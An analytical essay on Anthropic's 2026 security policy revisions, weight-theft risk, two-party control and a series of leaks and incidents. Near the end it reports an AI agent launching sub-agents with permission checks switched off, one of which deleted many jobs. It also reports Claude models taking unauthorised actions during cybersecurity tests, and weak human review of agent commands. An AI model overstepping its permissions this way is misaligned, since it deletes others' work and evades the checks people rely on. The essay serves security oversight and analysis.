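Anthropic does not name two-party control, SSDF or SLSA for any of the four thresholds. It does promise to keep its ASL-3 measures at least as robust as they are now, though the details may change. It also promises to maintain the protections described in its Risk Reports, a new type of publication on the dangers of its models, or report noteworthy changes. The first Risk Report includes two-party control, so Anthropic must now keep it or disclose a noteworthy change. This is more a duty to disclose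 than a duty to keep the control, but version 2.2 didn't mention the control at all.

Anthropic promises less about results in version 3.0 than it did in version 2.2, which required it to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model. The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects its measures to provide that level of protection, but can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Habryka's complaint about cloud providers relied on the old requirement. If he was right about the data centres, the same facts would not clearly violate version 3.0, as long as Anthropic kept its measures as strong as they had been.

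### Whether one company can act alone

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective-action problem. The danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that pauses to improve its protections may achieve little if the others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

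The critical review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the company had retained almost no meaningful commitments on when to release a model. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe enough, but it also decides what counts as a good one. This is largely true, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

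The collective-action argument is only partly convincing for weight security. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 27%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 20%, and if all three do, to about 3%. Most of the benefit requires everyone to act, as Anthropic says, but one company can remove more than a quarter of the risk by itself. The case for acting alone is stronger for a company whose model is clearly the most dangerous, because a thief can't get that model anywhere else.

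Anthropic retained two promises to delay development if necessary. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, and lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case for the safety of their models. Both depend on knowledge of other companies' private work, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's protection that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but this would not necessarily include a delay.

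The recommended security level also depends on which other companies join a credible industry-wide safety regime, because Anthropic wants developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside it. Members would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If Google joined, Anthropic could stop counting it as a potential attacker, even though Google develops its own models and also hosts Claude. That would settle part of the cloud dispute, but only if the regime prevented its members from stealing weights.

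Later revisions changed little about security. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated more clearly that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, and in version 3.3 it narrowed the threshold for the most destructive weapons. Version 3.2, released in April, allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and should do so next time. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic repeated that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

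### Insiders up to the chief executive

For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends restrictions that prevent employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from evading an internal policy on how staff may use the models. The concern includes theft, but staff tools can also have fewer restrictions than the public product, so a senior insider could misuse a model inside the company or secretly alter it.

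This goes far beyond the ASL-3 standard, which doesn't cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access. But Anthropic asks this of the industry without promising to do it itself. Its own plan at this threshold is to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. Such monitoring could expose a dishonest executive, provided whoever receives the alert has the power to act on it.

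Two-party control could also apply to a chief executive, but most possible approvers work for the chief executive. Google's engineers had warned that staff may feel unable to refuse a manager, and refusing the head of the company would be even harder. A credible rule would give the decision to someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an independent board member. Anthropic already does something similar by requiring that at least one board member be able to receive complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

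### Deadlines and self-graded results

Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public goals, not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. Its first security goal, set in February 2026, was to start between one and three ambitious research projects by 1 April. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and changed goals, lists the candidates, including a pilot of continuous background vetting for staff in high-risk roles and a pilot in which everyone, including researchers, would use models through a controlled interface instead of handling the raw weights. Both pilots resemble measures RAND had recommended in 2024, and either would have helped defend against the insiders whom the ASL-3 standard excludes from its scope. Anthropic chose two other projects, though it may be working on these ideas elsewhere.

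In one of the chosen projects, Anthropic built a small imitation of its research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks, to see how much the security would slow people down. An inventory of requirements and a rough estimate of costs and timelines were due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. On 19 October it said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments and an inventory of controls, but had not focused on the physical security measures that were also part of the goal. Anthropic's assessment is a little generous, although it published enough for readers to see why.

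The project may also have changed Anthropic's view of isolated networks. In May the company doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", though it didn't say whether those would include the models customers use.

The other project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models read and write. The signatures revealed one rare, harmless error. Signing extends the chain of custody from the model's files to its answers, which Sharif had said no production system had done. It helps against an intruder who secretly swaps or alters a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights. Anthropic reported the signing only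 for internal traffic, so customers presumably still can't check the answers they receive.

Two larger goals remain, with the same target dates as in the May edition of the Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to make progress towards keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to check them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. This could help with a weakness of two-party control, since the coworker who approves a request doesn't watch what happens next. By 1 July 2027, Anthropic wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was starting to build its own.

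The July deadline for Anthropic's broadest security goal may come too late by the company's own forecast. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before the deadline, and it recommends SL4 for the industry at that level of capability. It expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027.

### Two-party control in the Risk Reports

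Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists two-party control as one of ten notable security measures. A second employee must approve requests for access to model weights "and other sensitive resources". Anthropic's May 2025 description of the rule mentioned only weights. The new wording suggests wider coverage, but Anthropic doesn't name the other resources and removed part of the entry for public safety reasons.

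Several of the other measures make stolen credentials less useful. People with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain the weights, and those systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. A thief with only a copied password or login token would struggle to use it from another computer. The device and location checks would be less effective against malicious software on an engineer's own laptop, because it would be running on an approved device and probably in an approved location.

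In its February report, Anthropic still listed corporate espionage among the threats its measures are meant to stop and still excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as before. It did not say whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders, which was the central question in Karnofsky's argument with Habryka. Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

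The report also contains some of the best evidence about how carefully Anthropic's staff review requests. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, usually asks users to approve commands that aren't already on their approved list. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thought users had probably become less careful because nearly all the commands they see are harmless. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

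Coworkers who approve access to weights may do better, because they judge another person's request and presumably see far fewer requests. But the worked example assumes they wrongly approve only 5% of false requests, which now looks optimistic. Anthropic has not published a measured rate for its own approvers.

The second Risk Report, dated 14 August, again lists two-party approval. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten measures and didn't identify which six. In February, the only visible redaction in the list was attached to two-party control. There are good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether the withheld caveats are minor details or large exceptions.

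Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop the most capable state attackers. It expected the task to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. This gives some support to Habryka's suspicion that certain partners' data centres were less secure than others, though Anthropic named no company. Anthropic also argued that thieves have more reason to steal the weights if it vets customers more strictly and makes it harder to copy a model through its answers.

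### Leaks and unauthorised access

No theft of Claude's weights had become public by October 2026. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the public would not notice a thief running a stolen model in private. The known incidents exposed documents, code or the ability to query a model. Anthropic can cut off query access by withdrawing a key or closing an account, but it can't recall copied weights.

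*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay critical of AI companies' security, describes two leaks in March 2026. A misconfigured content management system, the software behind a company's web pages, revealed information about the model Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic intended. Later that month, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code. The essay covers each leak in only one sentence, so the details are less certain than those of incidents Anthropic described itself.

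Requiring approval for access to model weights would not have prevented either leak. Claude Code is a program that sends requests to a model, so its source code doesn't contain the weights. But a second person could check a change to a website's privacy settings, or the list of files in a software release, before either goes live. SSDF also asks developers to protect their code from unauthorised access. SLSA would have helped much less, because it shows how a package was built and not whether its contents should be public.

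The April incident was more serious. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private Discord channel had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) added that the group was not using the model for cyberattacks but still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

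Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, and said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an April incident in which contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic said it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody reached any weights or customer data.

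These two accounts probably describe the same incident, since they share the month, the model and the route through a vendor, but they differ on how the group got in. Either way, the group didn't need the kind of access that a coworker must approve under Anthropic's rule. An API key is a form of persistent access, since it usually works until someone cancels it. Anthropic could apply the July 2023 idea to these keys by giving contractors ones that cover a single stated task and expire within hours. Secure development matters too, since testing might have found the platform's flaw, and a platform needs to check who is making a request even if its address is hard to guess.

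Information sharing might also have helped. The group reportedly used details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, to help work out where the model was. If Mercor and its clients had quickly found out what the thieves learned about Anthropic, Anthropic could have changed its naming pattern before releasing the model. A sharing centre limited to AI developers might have missed this, because a supplier held the useful information.

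Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the conversations of contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the vendors, took part in 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) described this failure as the most serious matter in the August report. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

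Nobody stole anything in this case, but the gap began in the month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. One setting switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. A second person reviewing it might have questioned it. Routinely sending the system a forbidden question as a test would have been more reliable, because that doesn't depend on a reviewer understanding every effect of a setting.

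In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered this because the jobs had disappeared, as its monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to prove it. Google's engineers recommend requiring a second person's approval for this kind of action. That approval has to be outside the agent's control, since these agents ran with their permission checks switched off.

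Distillation, or copying a model's abilities through its answers, also differs from theft of weights. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) mentioned one illicit distillation case involving its most capable models. It said it shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and other companies where appropriate. This sharing is more useful against distillation than two-party control, because the copier uses the model as a customer and may have accounts with several developers.

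The critical essay takes the spring incidents as evidence of poor basic security at Anthropic. That is fair for the company's publishing process and its control over suppliers, but the incidents are weaker evidence about the systems that store weights, which have many more layers of protection. The essay itself places leading AI companies at about RAND's third security level and notes that Anthropic's list of approved programs belongs to the fourth.

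Its main proposal is to give stronger protection to internal models, starting with those riskier than anything a company has released. Anthropic's August report disclosed such a model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the company's best released model and is intended only for internal use. A model like this should be easier to protect, because Anthropic doesn't need to copy it to data centres around the world or let the servers that hold it send replies to millions of customers.

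### The changes Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of the company-wide security work the post describes had started in early April, before those incidents became public. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

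The change closest to the 2023 proposal concerns "standing access", or persistent access. Anthropic reduced the number of human and software accounts that have it on systems holding weights or customer data. In July 2023 it had proposed that nobody should have such access in production-critical environments, yet nearly three years later it was still reducing it. Anthropic gave no figures for the accounts and did not say it had removed them all. Its wording doesn't prove that any person had standing access to weights, since the human accounts may have been on systems with only customer data.

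Even a partial reduction in persistent access can lower the risk considerably. In the earlier example, giving ten of 100 accounts persistent access raised the yearly risk of exposure from 4.9% to 13.5%. Cutting those ten to two would lower it to about 6.7%.

Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Bandwidth limits slow a thief down but still let data leave, whereas the default block means the thief must also find or create an approved route. Other changes require internal services to verify each other's identity and make unexpected behaviour on the company's machines easier to see. Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most, but not all, internal use of its leading AI agents, which should reduce the gap that hid the deleted jobs.

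Anthropic asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt security practices, including running tests without internet access by default and keeping API keys outside the test environment. It was preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5, a later model than the one the Discord group accessed. These practices apply to suppliers and partners, which the July 2023 post barely covered, but they depend on each organisation to follow them.

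Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, on a review of the test incidents. That review does not have to cover how weights are protected or how many accounts have standing access. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about the incidents, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.
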